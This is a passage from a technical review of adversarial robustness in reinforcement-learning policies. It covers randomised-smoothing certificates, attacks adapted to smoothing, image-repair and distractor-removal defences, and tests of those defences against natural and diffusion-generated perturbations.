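$$L = \frac{\lambda_1}{N}\,\lVert D(y+\delta)-y\rVert_2^2 \;+\; \lambda_2 L_{\text{TD}}$$

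where N is the number of values in the observation. The first part penalises errors in the reconstruction. The second, L_TD, is DQN's usual loss. It makes the Q-values of the cleaned copy match a learning target that the program calculates from a clean next observation, much as SVEA does for altered images. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance between the two parts.

The second part matters because a denoised frame can look nearly right and still lead to the wrong action. If the denoiser removes the small ball from a *Pong* frame, few pixels are wrong, but the policy loses the ball's position, which is the most important information for choosing an action.

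At execution, S-DQN adds noise to several copies of the observation, denoises each one and takes a majority vote over the resulting actions. An ordinary DQN policy scored 0.99 on clean observations with this denoiser, compared with 0.42 with smoothing alone.

For PPO, Sun and colleagues trained the policy itself under smoothing, in a method called S-PPO. At each training step, S-PPO runs the policy on several noisy copies of the observation and takes the median output. PPO then updates the network using the rewards that this combined policy earns. Adding smoothing to ordinary PPO training raised the clean score from 0.87 to 0.93. With WocaR-RL, it lowered the clean score from 0.90 to 0.75 but raised the worst score under attack from 0.34 to 0.53.

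These methods weaken the main attraction of execution-time augmentation, that it needs no further training. The denoiser leaves the original DQN unchanged, so a developer could add it to a finished policy, but training the denoiser still requires access to the environment. S-PPO requires training a new policy.

Wang, Moore and colleagues (2025) agree in a follow-up study, *CAMP in the Odyssey*, that training should use the same noise as execution, because a mismatch lowers the reward. They also report that policies trained this way still earn much less with noise than they can without it. Their method adds a training objective that favours actions that stay the same under noise. To keep learning stable, the policy also imitates a second network trained in the usual way. The main benefit is in guaranteed returns, which the next section covers.

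### An attack designed for smoothed policies

A smoothed policy can also appear more robust than it is because the attack doesn't account for the smoothing. Projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard attack, repeatedly shifts the observation in small steps that push the network away from its preferred action. It normally calculates these steps from the observation without added noise. But a smoothed policy acts on noisy copies of the observation, and a change that misleads the network on the original may not mislead it on the copies.

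Sun and colleagues therefore include the noise and the denoiser when calculating each step. The table shows the effect on an ordinary DQN policy with a denoiser, with both attacks limited to 0.05.

| Game | No attack | Standard PGD | PGD designed for smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Pong* | 20.4 | 19.4 | 18.4 |
| *Freeway* | 34.0 | 32.0 | 6.6 |
| *RoadRunner* | 47,480 | 17,740 | 0 |

On average, the standard attack reduced the score by 23.6% and the redesigned attack reduced it by 61.8%. On *Freeway*, a tester who used only the standard attack would have concluded that the policy was almost unaffected.

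Adapting an attack to smoothing helps less when the attack is already strong. PA-AD, a stronger existing attack that uses the same kind of adversary as PA-ATLA, reduced the average score by 48.1%, or by 55.4% when adapted to smoothing. For PPO policies, the adapted attacks made no significant difference.

### Removing distractions from the image

Voting makes several versions of an observation but brings in no new knowledge about the scene. Other execution-time methods use outside knowledge to change what the policy receives. Hancock, Ren and Majumdar (2024), in *Run-time Observation Interventions Make Vision-Language-Action Models More Visually Robust*, do this with a program called BYOVLA ("bring your own VLA"), which paints distracting objects out of the camera image. It works in four steps:

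1. GPT-4o, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, looks at the first image and lists the objects and backgrounds that don't matter for the task.
2. A segmentation model finds the pixels that belong to each one.
3. The program blurs one object at a time, or adds noise to one background area, and measures how much the robot's planned movement changes.
4. If the change exceeds a limit, an image editor paints out the object or recolours the background.

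The third step measures the policy's sensitivity to a region r of the image:

$$\Delta(r) = \frac{1}{KT}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert a_t^{k}-\tilde{a}_t^{k}\rVert_2$$

Here a and ã are the robot hand's planned movements with the original and altered images. The formula averages over T planned steps and K repeated predictions, which some models need because their outputs are partly random. The limit was 2 millimetres for objects and 1 millimetre for backgrounds.

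Like voting, this method compares a policy's outputs on altered copies of an image, but it uses disagreement between them to find which part of the image is interfering with the policy. If an orange on the table changes how the robot reaches for a carrot, the program removes the orange from the image. Voting over randomly altered copies would leave the orange in most or all of them.

Hancock and colleagues tested BYOVLA on a real robot arm in a toy kitchen. Octo, a small vision-language-action model with 93 million parameters, put a carrot on a plate in 67% of attempts in a clear scene. Adding five irrelevant objects lowered its success rate by 40 percentage points, and BYOVLA restored it to about 67%. With 30 attempts per method, that is about 12 more successes. When the tiles behind the scene were yellow, BYOVLA raised the success rate by about 25 percentage points.

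Octo did worse when BYOVLA painted out every irrelevant object than when it left some in. In one example, the robot succeeded after BYOVLA removed a towel, an orange and a doughnut but left a knife and a cup. The robot failed when BYOVLA removed the knife and cup too. Octo had trained on cluttered kitchens, and the researchers suggest that a heavily edited image was therefore less like its training data than one with some clutter.

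For OpenVLA, the selective method had no clear advantage over the version that removed everything. Distractions reduced OpenVLA's success rate at putting an eggplant in a pot from 100% to 60%. Both versions raised it by 20 to 25 points, which is only three or four extra successes in 15 attempts. GPT-4o also often missed some of the irrelevant objects, such as lids on the stove.

The method also has practical drawbacks. Finding, testing and painting out the objects took about two seconds, long enough for Octo to make about 26 ordinary decisions, so Hancock and colleagues normally chose the objects to remove once, at the start of an attempt. This worked because only the robot and the object it handled moved, but a person walking into the scene would require new checks. The researchers also adjusted the limit for objects after a few trials in the same toy kitchen, so another scene might need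 different settings.

Removing objects can also delete information the task depends on. In *IA-VLA*, Hannus, Malin and colleagues (2025) study instructions such as "lift the second blue block from the right", which make no sense if the program paints out the other blocks. They use a larger model to identify the correct block, then cover everything else with a semi-transparent grey layer so that the other blocks remain faintly visible.

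Because these images look so different from ordinary ones, Hannus and colleagues train the robot's model on them too. Highlighting greatly improved success at lifting blocks, especially with unfamiliar instructions. But the model without highlighting did best at putting vegetables in pots when the instructions were familiar. Highlighting probably helps most when identifying the object is harder than moving it.

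### Moving an obstacle in the observation

A program can also change an observation deliberately to make a policy more careful. In *Robust RL Navigation Via Sensitivity-Aware Observation Augmentation*, Zhu, Simeon and Cognetti (2025) tested this on a quadrotor drone that has to fly through a gate. At execution, the program uses a model of the drone to predict where the existing policy would take it. It then calculates how far errors in the estimated position, the drone's physical properties and the obstacle's location could push the drone off this path. This gives a tube of possible positions around the predicted path.

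The program takes the largest deviation towards the obstacle and reports the obstacle as that much closer. If an obstacle is 1 metre away and the drone could drift 20 centimetres towards it, the program would report a distance of 80 centimetres, and the policy would keep further away. The number of inputs stays the same, so the PPO policy needs no retraining.

This is a deliberate version of the constant sensor error that made the lander settle in the wrong place. The error creates a safety margin here because the program sets its direction and size using a model of the risk. Voting usually adds noise in all directions, so it doesn't create this margin.

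| Outcome in 100 trials | Original policy | Changed observation |
|---|---|---|
| Passed through the gate | 21 | 14 |
| Did not pass, no collision | 60 | 75 |
| Collision | 19 | 11 |

Collisions fell by 42%, but successful flights also fell by a third. Most of the safety gain came from fewer trials ending in either a pass through the gate or a collision. Among those trials, the share of collisions fell only from 48% to 44%. That may be a good trade when a crash is far worse than a missed gate, but it does not make the drone better at getting through. The evidence is also limited, since two equally safe policies would differ by eight or more collisions by chance about one time in nine.

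### Giving the policy an estimate of the disturbance

Some problems require information that a single observation does not contain. If a robot's joint moves faster than commanded, the policy needs both the command and the movement to detect that something is pushing the joint. *DiAReL* (Malmir, Josifovski and colleagues, 2023) gives the policy this information as an estimate of recent disturbances.

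One method first trains a network on an undisturbed simulator. The network takes the robot's recent movements and estimates which command would have produced them. During later training and use, the program compares this estimate with the command the policy gave. If the policy's command was a speed of 0.3 and the joint moved as if it had been 0.8, the estimated disturbance is 0.5.

The program adds 15 of these estimates for each of the robot's two joints, covering the last 0.3 seconds, so the policy receives 35 numbers instead of the original five. A finished network with five inputs cannot accept the other 30, so Malmir and colleagues trained a new policy with PPO for 10 million steps. Unlike voting, this method cannot be added to a finished policy, even though the program calculates the estimates at execution.

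The task was to move a robot arm to a target and hold it there. In the clearest test, a constant disturbance acted on each joint in a random direction, at half the strength of the largest possible command. The policy with disturbance estimates held the arm in position better than an ordinary policy did, both in simulation and on a real arm. With the ordinary policy, the arm tended to swing around the target.

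The researchers also trained a policy that received its own past commands in place of the disturbance estimates. This policy had the same number of inputs, and in principle those commands contained the information it needed, but it learned more slowly and performed worse, so extra inputs alone do not explain the gain. The estimates help because a separate network has already calculated the disturbance from recent movements.

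A conventional controller, which commands a speed proportional to the remaining distance, beat all the learned policies when there was no disturbance. With the constant disturbance, it was much worse than the policy with estimates at holding the arm still.

A lasting disturbance suits this method because an estimate from the last 0.3 seconds is still useful for the next action. The advantage in holding the arm steady was smaller in broader tests that also varied the delay and the motors' response speed. A push that changes at random at every step would be even harder to handle, since past pushes don't help predict the next one.

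## Can noise added at execution time guarantee a policy's behaviour?

Noise added at execution time can guarantee a policy's behaviour, but only against small observation errors. If one action clearly ranks first when Gaussian noise is added to an observation, it provably stays first under any sufficiently small change to that observation. A related proof gives a minimum return for a whole episode. Both guarantees apply only to the smoothed policy, which chooses actions using noisy copies of each observation. For camera images, the changes they cover are usually too small to see.

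### From a clear majority to a guarantee

The method is randomised smoothing, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter developed for image classifiers in 2019. Like the smoothed policy, it takes a vote over noisy copies of the input. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains that the certified radius is the largest change to the input, in Euclidean norm, for which the proof guarantees the same winning answer. The method works equally well for a policy that chooses from a fixed list of actions.

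The proof relies on overlap. Noisy copies form a cloud around the observation, and an error of size r moves the whole cloud by r. If r is small compared with the noise's standard deviation σ, the old and new clouds mostly overlap, so the vote shares cannot change much. In the worst case, the winning action's share falls from p to

$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\frac{r}{\sigma}\right)$$

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. The runner-up's share can rise by the same rule with a plus sign. The certified radius R is the error at which the two could tie:

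$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_1)-\Phi^{-1}(p_2)\right)$$

where p₁ and p₂ are the vote shares of the top two actions.

Suppose σ is 0.05 and the lander's policy chooses the main engine for 90% of noisy copies and the left engine for 10%. The two inverse values are 1.28 and −1.28, so the radius is 0.025 × 2.56, or about 0.064. An error below 0.064 in one reading, or below 0.026 in each of the six continuous readings at once, cannot change which engine is chosen most often.

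The same radius covers much less on an image. With black as 0 and white as 1, a change of 0.064 spread evenly over 84 × 84 pixels is under 0.001 per pixel. One grey level in 255 is about 0.004, so the guarantee covers an even change of only about a fifth of a grey level per pixel.

The proof depends only on the vote shares, so it works for any model without modification, as *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) notes.

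### Estimating the vote shares

A program can only estimate the true shares from a limited number of copies, so it has to allow for sampling error. Sun and colleagues subtract a margin from the winner's share and add it to the runner-up's:

$$\Delta=\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{2m}}$$

where m is the number of copies and α is the accepted chance of error for each estimate. With their settings of 100 copies and α = 0.05, the margin is 0.12. The lander's estimated shares of 0.9 and 0.1 become 0.78 and 0.22, which reduces the radius from 0.064 to 0.038. With 10,000 copies the radius would be 0.061, but each decision would take 10,000 passes through the network.

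Even if all 100 copies agree, the certified radius cannot exceed 1.16σ. For σ = 0.1 that limit is 0.116, and Sun and colleagues' best *Freeway* policy reached 0.113. Its votes must have been nearly unanimous, so using more copies would probably have given a larger certified radius.

The guarantee still has two gaps. The 5% chance of error applies to each estimate, so a few radii in a long episode may be too large. The proof is also for a vote over unlimited copies. Near the edge of the radius, the top two actions are almost tied, so a vote over 100 copies may pick the wrong one by chance.

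### Certifying Q-values with CROP

CROP (Certifying Robust Policies), Wu and colleagues' method, averages Q-values instead of counting votes. The radius formula requires numbers between 0 and 1, so CROP rescales each average using the lowest and highest Q-values the network can produce.

This range strongly affects the radius. In an example from Sun and colleagues, σ is 0.1, there are 100 copies, and the top two actions have average Q-values of 3 and −3. The radius is 0.086 if Q-values range from −3.5 to 3.5, but only 0.007 if they range from −10 to 10.

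In CROP, Wu and colleagues estimate the range of Q-values from a sample of states and clip Q-values to that range. Sun and colleagues warn that too narrow an estimate would overstate the radius, but the guarantee still holds for a policy that acts on the clipped values. Voting doesn't need this estimate because vote shares always lie between 0 and 1.

Wu and colleagues used CROP to compare nine training methods. RADIAL had the largest radii on *Freeway*, and SA-Reg with convex relaxation had the largest on *Pong*. On *Freeway*, adding more noise at execution enlarged the radii of RADIAL and SA-Reg but barely helped policies trained normally or with Gaussian noise. On *Pong*, the radius rose and fell regularly during play, so training could concentrate on the moments when the policy is most vulnerable.

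With continuous actions, even a tiny error can change the output slightly, so no radius guarantees exactly the same action. Sun and colleagues instead prove bounds on the median action. With noise of σ = 0.2 and an error of at most 0.1, the new median must lie between the 31st and 69th percentiles of the original noisy outputs. If those percentiles are torques of 0.15 and 0.25, the median torque stays between those two values.

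### Why a guarantee for each action is not enough

If every error in an episode is smaller than the radius at that step, the policy takes the same actions and earns the same return. But if an error exceeds the radius at one step, the action may change and lead to states for which nobody has computed a radius. This can invalidate the guarantee for the episode even when the changed action is harmless, such as a paddle movement in *Pong* while the ball is moving away.

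CROP therefore has three ways to bound the return directly. If each error is at most ε, the combined error over H steps is at most ε√H. For example, if ε = 0.001, H = 2,500 and σ = 0.1, the combined error is at most 0.05, which is half of σ.

- **Average return.** This bound subtracts a share of the full range of possible returns. Here that share is 40%, or about 17 points on *Pong*, where scores run from −21 to 21.
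- **Percentile.** The p-th percentile of returns under attack is at least the p′-th percentile without one, where

$$p'=\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\frac{\varepsilon\sqrt H}{\sigma}\right)$$

With p = 50%, p′ is 31%. If 31% of noisy episodes score below 15 points, the median under attack is at least 15.

- **Search.** The program follows every sequence of actions that errors of size ε could cause and reports the lowest return. This works only in an environment without randomness, and the number of sequences can grow very quickly.

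In Wu and colleagues' tests, the percentile bound was much tighter than the bound on the average. The bound from the search often equalled the return under an actual attack, and in those cases it could not have been tighter. On *Pong*, though, the search gave a useful guarantee only for small errors and little added noise.

An adversary that reacts to the policy causes a further problem for the first two bounds. Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*, point out that an action can reveal something about the noise the program just added. If the lander unexpectedly fires its left engine, an adversary can infer which way the noise moved the reading and choose its next error accordingly. That error then depends on earlier noise, which violates the classifier proof's assumption that the noisy observations form a Gaussian cloud shifted by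 a fixed amount.

### A budget for the whole episode

Policy smoothing, the method of Kumar and colleagues, covers adversaries that react. At each step, the program adds fresh Gaussian noise to the observation once and acts on the result, without a vote. The adversary has a total budget B for the episode:

$$\sqrt{\sum_t \lVert \delta_t\rVert_2^2}\le B$$

where δ_t is its error at step t. It can spend the budget evenly or save it for critical moments. If the policy reaches a given return with probability p without an adversary, then with one the probability is at least

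$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\frac{B}{\sigma}\right)$$

This is the formula for a single vote share, with B in place of r. Kumar and colleagues first show that an adversary gains nothing by choosing errors at random. They then show that, in the worst case over all possible tasks, an adversary that reacts can do no more damage than one that puts its whole budget into one number in the first observation. This reduces the problem to a single shifted Gaussian, as before. CROP's percentile formula is the same calculation in another form, so the theorem extends it to adversaries that react.

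Suppose the lander touches down safely in 95% of episodes with noise of σ = 0.1. With a budget of 0.1, the guaranteed success rate is

$$\Phi(1.645-1)\approx 74\%$$

With a budget of 0.2, the guarantee is 36%. A budget of 0.1 allows one reading to be wrong by 0.1 at one step, or by 0.005 at each of 400 steps. A sensor that always reads 0.1 too high would need a budget of 2 over 400 steps, which reduces the guarantee to practically zero.

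To guarantee an average return, the program applies the formula to several thresholds. Suppose returns are never negative, and the policy earns at least 100 points with probability 0.99 and at least 200 with probability 0.90. Its average return is then at least 189 without an adversary. If the adversary has a budget of half of σ, the probabilities fall to 0.966 and 0.783, and the guaranteed average falls to about 175.

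Kumar and colleagues tested policies trained with the same noise that was added at execution, on a cart-pole, a hill-climbing car, *Freeway* and a single round of *Pong*. They estimated returns from 10,000 episodes per setting. On the cart-pole and *Pong*, the guaranteed average return was higher than the average return of unprotected policies under an actual attack. An attack on the smoothed policies reduced returns much less than the guarantee allowed, but Kumar and colleagues could not tell whether the guarantee was loose or the attack was weak.

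The method gave no useful guarantee for a full game of *Pong*, which lasts until one player has 21 points. The bound must hold even for tasks in which one early error ruins all later rewards, so it is loose for *Pong*, where a mistake in one round barely affects the next.

### How much return can smoothing guarantee?

Sun and colleagues calculated guaranteed returns from 1,000 noisy episodes per policy. The table compares ordinary DQN and PPO policies, smoothed only at execution, with S-DQN and S-PPO, which were trained for smoothing. Episodes lasted 2,500 steps in the three games and 1,000 for the robots.

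| Task | σ | Largest error per step | Smoothing only at execution | Trained for smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Pong* | 0.1 | 0.001 | −21 | 18 |
| *Pong* | 0.1 | 0.005 | −21 | 14 |
| *Freeway* | 0.1 | 0.001 | 13 | 31 |
| *Freeway* | 0.1 | 0.005 | 9 | 28 |
| *RoadRunner* | 0.05 | 0.001 | 500 | 32,215 |
| *RoadRunner* | 0.05 | 0.002 | 100 | 25,097 |
| Walker | 0.2 | 0.002 | 1,263 | 4,585 |
| Walker | 0.2 | 0.01 | 657 | 2,189 |
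| Hopper | 0.2 | 0.002 | 1,300 | 1,959 |
| Hopper | 0.2 | 0.01 | 895 | 1,206 |

Training for the noise raised the guarantee in every row. Combining S-PPO with SA-Reg raised it further, to 4,420 on Walker and 2,661 on Hopper at the largest error.

However, the errors in this table are tiny. On *Pong*, an error of 0.005 per step is just enough to change one pixel by one grey level in each frame. The attacks on Hopper in earlier sections could change each of its 11 readings by 0.075, a Euclidean change of up to 0.25 per step, which is 25 times the largest error in the table.

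Sun and colleagues also report guarantees for larger errors on *RoadRunner*, but 1,000 episodes are too few to support them. If these guarantees bound the median return, as in CROP, then a guarantee for an error of 0.005 per step requires finding a return so low that fewer than one in a million noisy episodes would fall below it.

### Attempts to improve the guarantee

In *ReCePS*, Mu, Marcolino and colleagues (2023) measure how far an adversary can shift the probabilities of whole episodes, then solve an optimisation problem to find the lowest average return within that limit, rather than considering each threshold separately. For Euclidean errors, they report tighter bounds than policy smoothing, especially on *Freeway* with large budgets, but the advantage shrank as the added noise increased.

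Their improvement calls for some caution, because policy smoothing already gives the best possible bound when nothing is known beyond the exact distribution of noisy returns. In a game whose return depends only on the first noisy reading, an adversary can reach the limits for all thresholds at once. Any valid improvement must therefore come from better handling of sampling error or of the gaps between thresholds. With 10,000 episodes, better handling of sampling error could improve the bound only slightly.

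Mu and colleagues' approach also covers other kinds of perturbation. One version limits the sum of the absolute errors in the readings, and another limits how many of the policy's actions an adversary may replace. The second version adds noise to the actions, so the program sometimes deliberately takes an action other than the best one.

Training can also aim for a better guarantee. Developers usually find the certified radius by trial and error, which gives the network no direct signal to learn from. Wang and colleagues derive a formula from the lowest sampled return, r₁, the probability p₁ of earning at least that much, and the average return ξ that the developer wants to guarantee:

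$$B=\sigma\left[\Phi^{-1}(p_1)-\Phi^{-1}(\xi/r_1)\right]$$

If r₁ = 100, p₁ = 0.99 and ξ = 80, the policy can tolerate a total error of about 1.5σ. Wang and colleagues then train the policy to increase the radius of each action, because small errors at each step add up to the loss over the episode. They report guaranteed returns up to twice as high as with earlier training methods.

A guaranteed average can still hide rare disasters. Li, Panda and Xiang (2026), in *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*, extend ReCePS to a measure that gives poor episodes more weight:

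$$U=\frac{1}{\beta}\ln \mathbb{E}\left[e^{\beta G}\right],\qquad \beta<0$$

where G is the return and a more negative β means greater aversion to risk. If a policy earns 100 in 90% of episodes and 0 in the rest, its average is 90, but with β = −0.05 this measure gives only 45. In their experiments, risk-averse training generally raised the guarantee, particularly for larger errors. Too much risk aversion lowered it again because the policies became overly cautious.

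### More noise, larger radius, lower return

For given vote shares, the radius is proportional to σ, so more noise strengthens the guarantee, but it also hides details that the policy needs. The table shows the largest radius that 100 unanimous copies can certify, alongside the clean scores Sun and colleagues measured for S-DQN.

| σ | Largest possible radius | *Pong* | *Freeway* | *RoadRunner* |
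|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.012 | 21.0 | 34.0 | 45,180 |
| 0.05 | 0.058 | 21.0 | 33.6 | 47,480 |
| 0.10 | 0.116 | 20.4 | 34.0 | 39,200 |
| 0.15 | 0.174 | 18.8 | 26.4 | 16,860 |

Raising σ to as much as 0.1 increases the radius and barely lowers the scores on *Pong* and *Freeway*. Raising σ from 0.10 to 0.15 cuts the *RoadRunner* score by more than half. These policies had a denoiser trained for the noise, and policies without that training usually lose more of their score.

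A policy can therefore have a large radius and still perform poorly. In Ahmed's grid experiments, the policies with smoothing added only after training had the largest average radius, 0.207, despite their low success rate. He ran his trained policy without smoothing and used its radius only to check how stable the network was. The unsmoothed policy performed better, but the guarantee did not apply to it.

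### What the guarantees leave out

**Larger changes.** Beyond the certified radius or budget, a policy may still work, but the proof no longer provides a useful limit.

If the wallpaper in a new scene changes half the pixels of an 84 × 84 image by 0.2 each, the Euclidean change is about 12, roughly a hundred times the largest radius that Sun and colleagues certified. The guarantee also does not ensure that the policy would choose the right action in an unfamiliar layout.

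A certified radius guarantees only that the action stays the same. If a state disturbance, such as a gust, actually moves the lander, the best action may change.

A guaranteed return applies only to the environment where the developer collected the sample episodes. If the simulator included random gusts, the guarantee covers gusts of the same strength and frequency. Stronger wind or different gravity would change the success rate used in the calculation, so the developer would have to run new episodes and recalculate the guarantee. The same is true when a policy moves from a simulator to a real robot.

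## Do the defences hold against changes they were not built for?

The defences mostly do not hold. They tend to help against changes that resemble the ones their developers planned for, and much less against others. Policies trained to withstand worst-case noise can still collapse when the image tilts by a degree or two, and false images that add or remove objects defeat every defence that researchers have tried them on. Results are better for new layouts and changed dynamics. Some policies cope with a new layout if they receive less irrelevant information, and a walking robot can recover part of its lost performance by adjusting its own network after deployment.

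### Brightness, blur and a slight rotation

Korkmaz (2023), in *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness*, altered the screen images of Atari games in simple ways that require no knowledge of the policy. The alterations were changes of brightness and contrast, blur, compression artefacts, small rotations, shifts of a pixel or two, and slight changes of perspective. Korkmaz measured the damage as a share of the largest possible loss:

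$$I = \frac{\text{clean score} - \text{altered score}}{\text{clean score} - \text{lowest possible score}}$$

An impact I of 0 means no loss, and 1 means total collapse.

Korkmaz trained ordinary policies with a refined version of DQN and found that very small alterations could ruin them. On *BankHeist*, a rotation of 1.4 degrees had an impact of 0.997, and a shift of one pixel in each direction had an impact of 0.985. An attack calculated for the specific policy did no more damage (0.982). Policies for *TimePilot* were more robust, with impacts of 0.58 to 0.66.

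Korkmaz then applied the same alterations to policies trained with SA-Reg and RADIAL, two of the worst-case methods described earlier.

| Alteration | *BankHeist*: ordinary | SA-Reg | RADIAL | *Pong*: ordinary | SA-Reg | RADIAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness and contrast | 0.97 | 0.88 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Compression | 0.98 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Perspective | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
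| Blur | 0.98 | 0.003 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| Rotation | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Shift | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Nearly every policy collapsed, so worst-case training gave little protection. The exception was blur, where SA-Reg kept almost all of its *BankHeist* score and both methods helped somewhat on *Pong*.

Korkmaz also concludes that worst-case training makes policies less robust to natural changes than ordinary training does. The evidence comes from a separate experiment that varied the strength of the alterations. Raising the brightness by 3.1 to 20 units ruined the performance of the policy with worst-case training but barely affected the ordinary one. Korkmaz reports that worst-case training was also less robust in a wide range of other settings. The table cannot be used to rank the policies, because its alterations reduced almost every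 score to the minimum.

One objection is that these defences were not designed to handle such changes. On a brightness scale of 0 to 255, a budget of 1/255 allows each pixel to change by one unit, and even the mildest of those brightness changes is about three times as large. Shifting the image by one pixel can turn a black pixel at the edge of an object white, a change of 255 units. A defence can therefore work as designed within its budget and still fail on these larger changes.

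That objection explains why the defences didn't help, but not why they would do harm. Korkmaz's explanation is that worst-case noise mostly adds fine, rapidly varying detail to an image, while a change of brightness affects broad areas, so training against one might leave a policy more sensitive to the other. This is still only a plausible hypothesis, because Korkmaz measured these patterns in the images, not in the policies. A developer who expects changing light should test for it directly, even if the policy has done well against worst-case noise.

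### Images with a different meaning

Blur and rotation leave the objects in a scene where they were. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning*, developed an attack called SHIFT that can remove or move them. It uses a diffusion model, a network that generates an image by starting from random noise and cleaning it up in steps. The attack has three parts:

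1. The model trains on ordinary episodes and learns to generate a plausible next image from the preceding ones.
2. During an attack, the program steers each image towards one that makes the policy choose an action with a low Q-value in the true state.
3. A second network, which has learned what normal images look like, corrects unrealistic details before the policy receives the image.

One version, SHIFT-O, generates each image from the true history. In a driving simulator, it can erase a pedestrian from a crossing while leaving the rest of the street in place. The other, SHIFT-I, continues the false history the policy has already received. It can show a consistent sequence in which the car has passed the crossing, although the real car has not.

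Sun, Liu and colleagues tested five defences. SA-Reg and WocaR-RL appeared in the earlier experiments, and CAR-DQN is another worst-case training method. DP-DQN and DMBP use their own diffusion models to reconstruct the true image before the policy acts. Each cell below shows the average return under SHIFT-O, then SHIFT-I, with an attack at every step.

| Policy | *Pong* | *Freeway* | *Doom* | AirSim driving |
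|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DQN, no attack | 21.0 | 34.1 | 75 | 40.3 |
| Ordinary DQN | −21.0 / −21.0 | 1.2 / 12.2 | −354 / −318 | 9.8 / 6.2 |
| SA-Reg | −21.0 / −20.8 | 19.4 / 19.4 | −375 / −337 | 5.4 / 3.7 |
| WocaR-RL | −21.0 / −21.0 | 20.2 / 20.2 | −300 / −310 | 5.2 / 5.1 |
| CAR-DQN | −20.8 / −21.0 | 10.2 / 15.0 | −335 / −336 | 0.9 / 0.6 |
| DP-DQN | −20.6 / −21.0 | 21.8 / 10.6 | −116 / −303 | 18.8 / 4.8 |
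| DMBP | −14.0 / −20.6 | 22.0 / 19.2 | −185 / −302 | 20.8 / 6.2 |

The defences helped most on *Freeway*, where attacked policies with SA-Reg or WocaR-RL still scored more than half as much as an unattacked ordinary policy. On the driving task, all three worst-case training methods did worse under attack than ordinary DQN. They may also have scored lower without an attack, but the comparison includes that score only for ordinary DQN.

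SHIFT-O was much weaker on some tasks when it attacked less often. When it altered only a quarter of the steps, most policies for *Doom* kept returns of 55 to 65. SHIFT-I remained effective at the same nominal rate, partly because it keeps showing generated images between attacks so that the false sequence stays consistent.

### What a pixel budget leaves out

A comparison on *Freeway* shows that limits on pixel changes are a poor guide to harm. Against the DP-DQN defence, the standard PGD attack with a budget of 15/255 reduced the return only to 29.0. SHIFT-O reduced it to 21.8, although its images were much closer to the true ones on a common measure of visual similarity (0.999 out of 1, against 0.75 for PGD).

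Small changes spread over a whole image and large changes to a few pixels have different effects. Changing every pixel of an 84 × 84 image by 15/255 produces a change with a Euclidean size of about 4.9. Erasing a 4 × 4 pixel object that differs from its background by half the brightness range produces a Euclidean change of only 2.0. Under the maximum norm, erasing the object is more than eight times as large a change and exceeds a budget of 15/255. If the object is an approaching car, its absence matters far more than faint noise across the image.

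A larger budget would not solve the problem, because driving on is usually the right response to an image of an empty crossing. A policy trained to brake at every empty crossing would be useless. The policy needs other evidence, such as earlier images or a separate distance sensor.

SHIFT-O, one of the two versions of the SHIFT attack, makes objects vanish suddenly, which a policy with a good memory might notice. The other version, SHIFT-I, avoids sudden changes but drifts away from reality, so even one reliable reading could reveal it. Sun, Liu and colleagues found no single attack that changed the meaning of the scene, matched the policy's past observations and stayed close to the true events.

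These results apply to an attacker that knows the policy and its defences, has continuous access to the true state and can replace the images, so they do not show how often ordinary camera faults will cause accidents.

### Damage that changes during an episode

Real visual faults often change while a policy is running, as when rain starts, a room gets darker or a robot's movement blurs its camera. In *Agent-Centric Observation Adaptation for Robust Visual Control under Dynamic Perturbations*, Fang, Guo and colleagues (2026) built a test with seven kinds of image damage: rain, snow, haze, motion blur, noise, low light and compression. At each step, the current kind continues with a probability of 80%, so it lasts five steps on average before another replaces it. Its severity also drifts, but the simulated physics does not change.

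Switching between kinds of image damage made the task moderately harder. Across eight simulated tasks, Dreamer V3 scored 769 on clean images, 594 when one kind of damage lasted a whole episode, and 562 when the kind kept changing. FTR, a method that adapts to its test environment, lost more from switching, falling from 376 to 316. This may be because it adapts to one kind of damage just as another begins.

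These averages combine very different results across tasks. The damage reduced Dreamer V3's return from 749 to 13 on a running task, but by only 6% on a walking task.

ACO-MoE, a defence by Fang and colleagues, repairs each image before the policy receives it. A small router network chooses one of several repair networks to restore the image and, in the simulated tasks, remove the background. ACO-MoE treats each frame separately, so it doesn't need to relearn anything when the damage changes. It raised the average return under switching damage from 562 to 730, recovering 81% of the return lost to the damage.

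The repair networks had trained on the same seven kinds of damage, so this does not test unforeseen changes. Fang and colleagues also tested them on six kinds that were absent from training. The average return was then between 536 and 744, or 70% to 97% of the return on clean images, so the repair partly carries over to new kinds of damage.

They also tested the method on a real robot arm controlled by π0.5, the VLA from the image-augmentation experiments. The arm had to place a cube in a box or a cup on a coaster, with 20 attempts per task in each condition.

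| Condition | Cube, no repair | Cube, repaired | Cup, no repair | Cup, repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Digital motion blur | 1 | 19 | 2 | 16 |
| Dim room with added noise | 0 | 18 | 0 | 15 |

The result in the physically dim room is more convincing because the repair networks had trained only on digitally darkened images. Digital tests can also be too easy, since the unrepaired policy succeeded in at least 8 of 10 attempts under severe digital darkening but never in the dim room. The repair added about 1% to the VLA's decision time.

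### Hiding what the policy does not need

Repairing an image cannot help if the image is accurate but the layout is new. A policy may have memorised a route through its training environment using details irrelevant to the task. One remedy is to remove those details so that the policy has less to memorise.

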